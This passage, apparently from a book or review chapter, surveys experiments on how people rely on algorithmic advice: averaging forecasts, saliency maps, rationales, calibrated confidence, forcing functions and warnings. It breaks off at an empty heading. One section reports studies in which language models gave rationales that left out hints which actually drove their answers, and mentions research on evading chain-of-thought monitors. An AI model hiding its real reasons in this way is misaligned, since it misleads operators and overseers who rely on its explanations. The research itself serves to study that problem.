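Even an operator who knows exactly what information an AI lacks may use that knowledge badly. Suppose the manager of a sandwich shop gets a daily sales forecast from software that has no data on local events. One day the software forecasts 100 sandwiches, but he knows that a concert next door will add 50. On an ordinary day, it again forecasts 100, and he has a feeling that sales will reach 120. Both times he averages the software's forecast and his own, so he plans for 125 sandwiches on the day of the concert and 110 on the ordinary day.

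| | Right answer | Machine | Manager | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert day | 150 | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| Ordinary day | 100 | 100 | 120 | 110 |

This is naive advice weighting, which means averaging one's own estimate with the machine's at a fixed weight, whether or not one has information the machine lacks. Because the weight is fixed, he relies on the machine too much on the concert day and too little on the ordinary day.

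Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem. If there is a concert one day in ten, the even average is off by 11.5 sandwiches a day (0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 10). The error would be 18 if he used only his own estimates and 5 if he used only the machine's. No fixed weight brings it below 5, so if averaging were the only way to use what he knows, he would do best to ignore it. But he would get every day right if he added 50 to the machine's forecast on concert days and left it alone on other days.

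Averaging is often sensible when neither side has special information. If the software had forecast 90 and the manager 120 on a day when the shop sold 105, the average would have been exactly right. The mistake is to give the manager's forecast the same weight when it is based on a known concert as when it is based on a vague feeling.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested for this habit by showing people an algorithm's predictions and asking them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

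In a second experiment, the researchers tried feature transparency, which means showing users which features the algorithm uses, without necessarily revealing its inner workings. This reduced the error by 25%. For the shop manager, the list of features might include the day of the week and the weather, but no local events. He would then know that he should raise the forecast for the concert but not for a sunny Saturday, which the forecast already takes into account. If the list did include local events, he should leave the forecast alone on concert days too.

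A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information that only they had. The error fell by 34%. This is close to Meehl's advice, because it makes the formula the starting point and requires a specific reason to depart from it. It works only if the reason is good. A manager who wrongly believes that full moons increase sandwich sales will see that the moon isn't on the algorithm's list of factors and add 20 to the forecast.

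A list of features also helps operators notice only factors that the system never receives. The doctor with the faulty infection score would find the blood test on the list and have no way of knowing that the training data contained no results above 100. The radiologist could not learn from any such list that a new virus has changed what a familiar shadow means.

### Reminding people what the model cannot see

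Simply pointing out the missing factors had less effect in another experiment. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023), 664 people predicted the prices of houses in an American town. They saw eight features of each house and a model's prediction based on only five of them. The number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the building's materials were withheld from the model. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then judged 12 more without feedback.

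One group received no prompts. A second learned at the start which three features the model lacked, and a third was also reminded of them, with the features highlighted, for every house. On average, all three groups beat the model.

| Prompts | How much closer than the model to the true price |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

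Neither kind of prompt significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no prompt. But with constant reminders, the predictions of experienced participants, those who had spent a lot of time looking at homes online, became much easier to explain as a combination of the model's estimate and the three missing features. Without constant reminders, some experienced participants dismissed the model altogether. One, who knew it lacked information, wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". With the reminders, others described starting from the model's price and adjusting it for the bathrooms and materials.

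People may have gained little from the prompts because they had already worked out what the model was missing. They had only eight features to look at, and feedback during practice showed them when the model's price was too low for a house with good materials. Even participants without prompts learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating. A doctor or caseworker may have hundreds of items to check and rarely get such quick feedback. Reminders could help them more, but this experiment can't show that they would.

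Less experienced people who saw the prompt only at the start made slightly larger errors than those who saw none, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a single warning lowered people's trust in the model without teaching them how to correct it. People told only once that the model was incomplete may have felt free to change its price for any reason, while those reminded constantly were directed to the same three reasons each time.

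Not every missing feature called for a correction. Heating was one of the best predictors of price by itself, but other features already accounted for its effect, and adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Participants did not count it twice, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating and participants could see that it explained little.

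### Hotline staff and a faulty risk score

The best field evidence that operators can work around missing information comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a tool that turns government records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home reaches 18, staff must investigate unless a supervisor approves otherwise.

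For more than a year, a fault caused the tool to read some facts about families' histories as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to put a family on the wrong side of the threshold.

When the tool's score required a family to be investigated, staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They investigated 66% of all such families, and 57% of those whose recalculated score would not have required an investigation. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken scores and followed the rest.

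Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. The county learned this only about families it investigated, so nobody knows how many of the rest needed help.

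These figures don't prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. A caseworker who heard an alarming call would have wanted to investigate regardless of the score on the screen. Among families whose recalculated score was high enough to require an investigation, staff investigated about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right, which suggests that they relied mainly on other evidence in these cases. But they weren't ignoring the tool in general. After they started using it, they investigated 71% of families in this group, up from 58%, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

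The fault was also unusually easy to work around. Staff could still look up the correct family histories in the county's records, and they had information from the call itself, which the tool never receives. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff hired later, who have always worked with a score, might not do as well. In later interviews cited by Holstein and colleagues, hotline staff said they were unsure which information the model had and wanted the display to make this clearer.

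The tool displayed a number without the facts behind it. If it had listed them, staff might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault much sooner. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

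## What explanations reveal and how operators respond to them

If the pneumonia software flags a scan because of the marker in its corner, a heat map that colours the marker red could let the radiologist catch the mistake in seconds. This works only if the map shows what the software used, and if she looks at it and draws the right conclusion. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to the reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader reach a goal, such as a better decision). A red patch over a cloudy part of the lung would look plausible to a radiologist even if the software had used only the marker.

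### How software computes a heat map

In the simplest method, a program greys out one small square of the scan at a time, reruns the pneumonia software and records how far the score falls. Suppose covering the marker lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.30, while covering the cloudy patch lowers it only to 0.78. The program then colours the marker dark red, for a fall of 0.53, and the patch pale pink, for a fall of 0.05.

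Instead of covering each square in turn, gradient methods use calculus to work out how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. LIME, a widely used surrogate method, makes many copies of the scan with random parts greyed out and collects their scores. It then fits a simple formula with one weight for each part, and that weight sets the part's colour.

Even a program without bugs can produce a misleading map. Suppose the portable machine prints its marker in two corners and either one is enough for a high score. Covering one marker at a time leaves the score at 0.83, so the map shows neither. Gradients can miss a marker for another reason. If the score rises with the marker's brightness up to a point and then stays flat, slightly changing a very bright marker has no effect, so its gradient is zero even though removing the marker would make the score drop sharply.

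### Maps that barely depend on the model

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods had a more basic fault. They reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and redrew the map after each layer. In another, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which left no real link between image and label to learn.

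When the researchers randomised the model's upper layers, maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Maps from two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. The maps from these two methods looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge-detecting program can do without any learning. On a chest X-ray, such a map might follow the ribs and the border of the heart regardless of which parts of the image the software had used.

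A map that passes these tests depends on the model but may still describe it incorrectly. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun and colleagues tested eight methods more broadly on medical images. Among other things, they checked whether a map found the abnormality and whether two networks trained for the same task produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one test.

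### Rationales that leave out the reason

A language model can write a fluent rationale for its answer, but the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that the rationale includes what drove the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their rationales almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for A based on the content of the question.

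Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do better but still often omit what influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an operator can't take detail as a sign of honesty.

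Suppose a language model reads a patient's file and changes its diagnosis from bronchitis to pneumonia because the referring doctor wrote "probably pneumonia", but its explanation mentions only the fever and the cough. A radiologist who reads the explanation will think she has two independent opinions in favour of pneumonia, when the model is only repeating the doctor's.

These experiments used planted hints and models that have since been superseded. An omission from a rationale doesn't prove that the rest of it is false. Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning reveals more when the model can't solve the problem without it. The tests may also be unreliable, since researchers usually have no independent record of a model's true reasons to compare with its rationale. Part of Sun's thesis therefore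 examines how far existing measures of faithfulness can be trusted.

### Why early experiments looked promising

Even a faithful explanation is useful to an operator only if it changes the right decisions. Many early experiments found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI's predictions came with explanations. But in the experiments that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with or without it. In one, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's predictions and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

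With an AI like that, anything that makes people agree more will raise their accuracy. Suppose a yes-or-no explanation system leads an operator to accept an extra share x of outputs, picked at random, from a machine that is right a share a of the time. Each extra acceptance corrects a mistake if the machine is right and causes one if it is wrong, so

change in accuracy = x × a − x × (1 − a) = x × (2a − 1).

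If an operator accepts ten more outputs in every hundred, her accuracy rises by 7.4 percentage points with a machine that is right 87% of the time, and she doesn't need to understand anything to get that gain. With a machine that is right half the time, her accuracy doesn't change.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

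On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, accuracy was 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone in any task. Highlights chosen by a person instead of an algorithm didn't help either, so poor explanations from the algorithm were probably not the whole problem.

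The averages hid changes in opposite directions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations were about 5 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy, and participants saw the correct answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to ignore the AI because its errors were so obvious.

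### Fewer mistakes of one kind, more of the other

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found the same trade-off with written rationales. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 gave them a verdict, which was right in 80% of cases, and sometimes a rationale.

| Participants and display | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy | Seconds per item |
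|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% | 5.9 |
| Tutors, verdict and rationale | 75.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% | 10.3 |
| Others, verdict only | 75.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 6.9 |
| Others, verdict and rationale | 79.7% | 11.5% | 74.8% | 11.9 |

For the tutors, the rationale reduced under-reliance by 5 points on the 80% of items where GPT-4 was right and raised over-reliance by 9 points on the other 20%. The net gain was about 2 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9), which was not statistically significant. If GPT-4's verdicts had been right only half the time, the same changes would have produced a net loss of 2 points. The over-reliance rates are high partly because the items were hard. On the items GPT-4 got wrong, participants working without help were also wrong more than half the time.

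Highlighted phrases had no significant effect on either kind of mistake, but they took about as long to read as the rationales.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 200 participants decided whether each of 12 used cars cost more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw a SHAP feature attribution. The AI had been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs until it was right half the time, so that simply agreeing with it gave no advantage. On average, each participant gave up one right answer after wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers after right advice, so the advice lowered their accuracy overall.

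After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and assign it more responsibility. Greater trust and assigning more responsibility were both associated with giving up more right answers. But when trust and assigned responsibility were equal, participants who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people judge advice but also makes them defer to it.

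The experiment supports this account less firmly than it may seem. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, or about 0.3 more abandoned answers per person out of 12, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the rest of the account comes from ratings participants gave afterwards. Someone who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify having done so.

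### Readable formulas and biased diagnoses

Showing operators the whole model doesn't necessarily help them find its errors either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

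People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than other participants did, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

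The researchers suspected that the formula had drawn attention away from the apartment. In the last experiment, they added a note to some screens pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. When people saw the note, the formula put them at almost no disadvantage. The radiologist could similarly miss a surgical scar outside the coloured areas of a heat map if she was studying the colours.

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with deliberately biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Their 457 participants read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some AI predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a biased one, such as a model that always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat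 maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without any AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11 points. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, and this gain could be due to chance. The margin of error reaches up to 7 points, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but the experiment gives good reason to think they did not undo most of the harm. These maps were also unusually favourable to the clinicians, because they correctly indicated that something was wrong.

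*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some of them with heat maps. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas. Other studies in the review found that complicated explanations overloaded people and very simple ones misled them.

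The review doesn't calculate an average effect. It also excludes conference papers, where computer scientists publish many of these experiments. Because it selects studies of over-reliance, it may make the problem look more common than it is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's broader meta-analysis of 106 studies, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), found no significant sign that explanations changed how well people and AI performed together.

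### Why a weak explanation can persuade

People can respond to the presence of a reason without weighing its content. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added that they had to make copies, which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost the same as the 94% who agreed when the person said they were in a rush. With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, perhaps because people think harder about a larger request.

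Operators can also take an explanation as a sign of competence. An operator who sees a neat chart with every output may conclude that the system is good and its makers are careful, and this impression will be just as strong when the system is wrong. In a task using beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues found that 70% of people who saw the best-liked explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, although the first group's decisions were no more accurate.

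Numbers can have this effect even when people don't know what they mean. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, describe an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. The robots moved identically but described their actions differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated what it was doing, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, which don't explain why one move is better than another.

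People with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. One participant with an AI background said that maths had "an aura of intelligence", and several others in that group thought they could use the numbers later to predict or repair the robot. Those without the background tended to think that a robot must be clever if they couldn't understand it. The participants only watched videos, so the experiment measured their impressions of the robots but not whether they would follow a robot that was wrong.

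Operators may also stop checking because they think they understand the system. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked, and Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues showed people feature attributions for an AI system. These people also lowered their ratings of their own understanding after answering questions about how the system behaved. Radiologists rarely take such a test at work, so one who has seen a hundred heat maps may feel that she knows how the software reads a scan without ever having tried to predict its answer.

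### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations do reduce over-reliance in some experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In many experiments, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so it gives people no new reason to check. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile if

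chance of an error × share of errors the check reveals × cost of an error > effort of checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people and a simulated AI that predicted which of four exits led out of a maze and was right 80% of the time. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents and a check reveals every error. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average. The table below shows the argument's predictions for invented levels of effort.

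| Maze and explanation | Effort of checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no explanation | 2 cents | Yes |
| Small maze, highlighted path | 1 cent | Yes |
| Large maze, no explanation | 15 cents | No |
| Large maze, written directions | 12 cents | No |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 4 cents | Yes |

The results fit these predictions. Without explanations, people over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right…") were no better than no explanation. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent, which is consistent with people weighing effort against reward.

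The researchers also made the errors very obvious. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, and for 15 people the highlight turned blue from that point on. None of them accepted a wrong answer. Each person saw only three wrong answers, for a total of 45 decisions, but the result shows that over-reliance is not inevitable.

A maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone only when they let the person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. A heat map shows a radiologist where to look, but a red patch over the left lung could mean pneumonia, an old scar or a mistake by the AI.

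A quick check can even replace a better one. Suppose the radiologist's full check takes two minutes and catches 60% of the software's errors, while a glance at the heat map takes five seconds and catches 10%. If she relies on the glance alone, she saves nearly two minutes but misses 90% of the errors instead of 40%.

### Explanations and the evidence behind them

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let people consult documents as well as the AI's explanation. Their 208 participants read eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict, a level of certainty and two documents that participants could open with a click. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. One group also read a rationale for the verdict,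 another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third got no real explanation.

Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 39% of the wrong verdicts when given a rationale, 32% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% when given neither, but these differences were not significant. People reported using the documents more often than any other information, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies where people had to follow links to outside websites, 10% to 28% did.

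Participants read less when they had an explanation. Only 55% to 57% of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Reading less may have been a sensible way to save time, since participants with explanations did not rely on significantly more wrong verdicts. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance. It also can't show what would happen if the documents were long or technical, or if the explanation quoted them selectively. Participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the documents less, so the people who most needed to check its verdicts may have been the least likely to do so.

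Participants did not know where the documents came from, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source, so the form of evidence can also persuade people.

### Whether operators need explanations

Explanations have sometimes exposed a bad model. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Ten students said they trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of the images it used, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

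These students were judging a whole model and had time to compare examples, whereas most of the disappointing experiments asked people to judge one output after another. A hospital deciding whether to buy the pneumonia software could learn a lot from heat maps of 200 scans if many of them highlighted the marker, even if a single map would rarely help the radiologist with one patient.

Explanations can also serve purposes other than catching errors. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. A rejected borrower may have a right to an explanation even if it doesn't make the bank's staff more accurate.

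The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that always matched a model would be the model itself, so any simpler one must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the operator can't tell whether the current case is among the other 10%. Rudin also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate. On data from a Florida county, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts.

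Rudin's argument is strongest for records with a modest number of meaningful features, where experts can inspect a model before anyone uses it. The pneumonia researchers could see the asthma rule in a readable model and change it. Her argument is harder to apply to X-rays, where the features are pixels, although she and others have built image models that compare parts of a picture with examples. Readable models can also become too long to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and found that accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. The apartment experiments also showed that people can understand a formula well and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

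Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reject explanations as a safeguard for individual patients. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they write that a heat map shows where a network found something useful but not what it found there. A coloured area of lung may contain a cloudy patch, part of the heart's outline and a texture that no human would notice. In another case of human projection, the doctor assumes that the network used what she would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues instead recommend thorough testing in many hospitals and patient groups. They compare AI with drugs that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

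Such tests would have revealed that software depending on a marker fails at hospitals without it. But the tests give error rates for groups of patients, and the radiologist still has to decide about the patient in front of her. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept this limit. They argue, however, that current explanations don't overcome it and may falsely reassure the radiologist. They still think explanations can help developers find faults.

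In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, another computer scientist, proposes that a system should present evidence for and against each option the operator is considering, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. For the radiologist's patient, it might list the cloudy patch and the fever as evidence for pneumonia, and the same patch on last year's scan as evidence against it. With no recommendation to accept, she would have to weigh the evidence herself.

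Among these experiments, the closest test of Miller's idea is a version of the display by Bansal and colleagues that highlighted words in favour of both answers. When the AI was unsure, people who saw this version agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only the words supporting its answer, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The display still included a recommendation, so it did not fully test his idea. The maze experiments also show a drawback of his proposal. If going through the evidence for and against every diagnosis takes as long as reading the scan, a radiologist with 60 scans left will have little reason to do it.

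## What helps operators catch machine errors

A radiologist with 60 scans left to read can ignore a heat map or a list of evidence. Some designers therefore change her workflow so that she thinks about a scan before she can accept the software's output. Other measures are meant to correct her beliefs about the software, or they remove some scans from her workload.

### Deciding before seeing the output

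A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). About 200 people recruited online chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to ask for the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some answered before seeing it and could then change their answer.

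*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that when the AI was wrong, people who had to take one of these steps did better than people who got explanations. But they disliked the steps and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who already enjoyed effortful thinking benefited most, so the steps may least help the operators who are least inclined to check.

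Making operators record a judgment or wait before they see the machine's answer protects their own search for evidence. If a radiologist has to record a diagnosis before she sees the software's flag, her trust in the software can't shorten her first look at the scan, but the software can't save her time on that look either. A 30-second wait on each of 120 scans would add an hour to her day.

Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn, which may be why the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' four medical studies often kept a wrong first answer.

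Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a version that interrupts people less. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, helped by a face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one condition, the model's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, the 86 participants answered first and saw the model's answer only if it contradicted theirs, which happened on about 15% of pairs. The rates below are calculated from the shares of decisions that the researchers report.

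| | Advice shown at once | Own answer first, advice only if it conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 28% | 38% |
| Under-reliance | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. Answering first helped people when the model was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than people who had seen its answer from the start. Answering first gave participants some protection against abandoning a right answer, which they did only 16% of the time when the model's wrong answer conflicted with it. But it didn't protect them against mistakes they shared with the model. On 26% of the model's errors, the participant had already made the same mistake, so they saw no conflict and didn't look again.

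In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose when to see the model's answer. They asked for it on 27% of pairs and were then more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. A third experiment always showed the model's answer and let people ask for a score of how similar the two faces were. People asked for the score on 20% of pairs where the model was wrong and 12% of pairs where it was right, so they seem to have had some sense of when to doubt the model. Seeing the score did not make them more accurate.

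### Confidence scores that match the record

Operators can use a confidence score to decide which outputs to check more closely, but only if the score is calibrated. To check calibration, a hospital can group past outputs by the confidence the software displayed and count how many in each group were right.

| Confidence displayed | Outputs | Right | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
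| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The software is calibrated in the bottom row and overconfident in the other two. Suppose the radiologist is right on 78% of such scans by herself and follows the software whenever it displays a figure above 78%. On the 400 scans in the top two rows, she will be right 290 times, compared with 312 if she had used her own judgement.

The hospital can correct the display by replacing each score with the share of outputs with that score that were right, as in the last column. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful, though. Software that displayed 68% for every output would also be calibrated, because 410 of the 600 were right, but it wouldn't help her choose which scans to check.

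Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how an AI's confidence scores affected 184 people who solved logic puzzles with its help. Well-calibrated scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, and miscalibrated ones by 2%, an increase that could be due to chance. People tended to accept wrong answers that came with high confidence. When the scores were miscalibrated, low confidence also led them to reject right answers.

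Participants found the AI more useful when its confidence scores were well calibrated, but also whenever the scores were high. This gives a manufacturer who wants satisfied customers a reason not to correct an overconfident display.

Even when scores are calibrated, people don't make full use of them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web. For some statements they also saw a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o, which had no web access, and for others they saw only the overall share of true statements. The researchers explained what calibration meant and tested whether participants understood.

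Seeing the probability raised participants' accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73.3% they could have reached by always following it. Showing one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) worked as well as showing the exact figure, with an accuracy of 72.5%, so a simple display may be enough.

The researchers trace the shortfall mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. A better display of the machine's confidence can't correct this overconfidence. Software could perhaps show the radiologist her own record next to the machine's, but this experiment did not test that.

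### Warnings

A warning is the easiest measure to add, because it needs only one sentence on a screen. It acts on the operator's beliefs about the machine, as does describing the machine as a black box instead of giving it a human name. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with students and people recruited online. Participants classified tissue images for an invented disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 images for them and got ten wrong, all of which had the same 60:40 mix of colours.

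In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group read neither. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the share of the ten images that participants got wrong while the AI was on.

| Experiment | No accuracy information or warning | With information or warning | No AI |
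|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 29% | 13% ("20% wrong"), 20% ("80% correct") | not tested |
| Second (198 people) | 30% | 17% | not tested |
| Third (243 people) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Stressing the risk of error appears to have worked better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted images. In the first experiment, warnings did not appear to make people reject good advice, since the groups did about equally well on the other images.

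The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that worked without AI. This time, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People without AI got 4% of the images wrong, so nearly all the mistakes in the other two groups came from following the AI. The warning may still have helped later. After the researchers switched the AI off, the unwarned group kept making the AI's characteristic mistake significantly more often than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not.

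In the first experiment, the uninformed participants gave the most accurate estimates of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%) but still made the most errors by following it. They gave these estimates after the task, so they may have learned the rate too late to act on it. But the result fits Skitka's, and suggests that an operator can know how often a machine fails and still not check the case in front of her.

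### Practice on known failures

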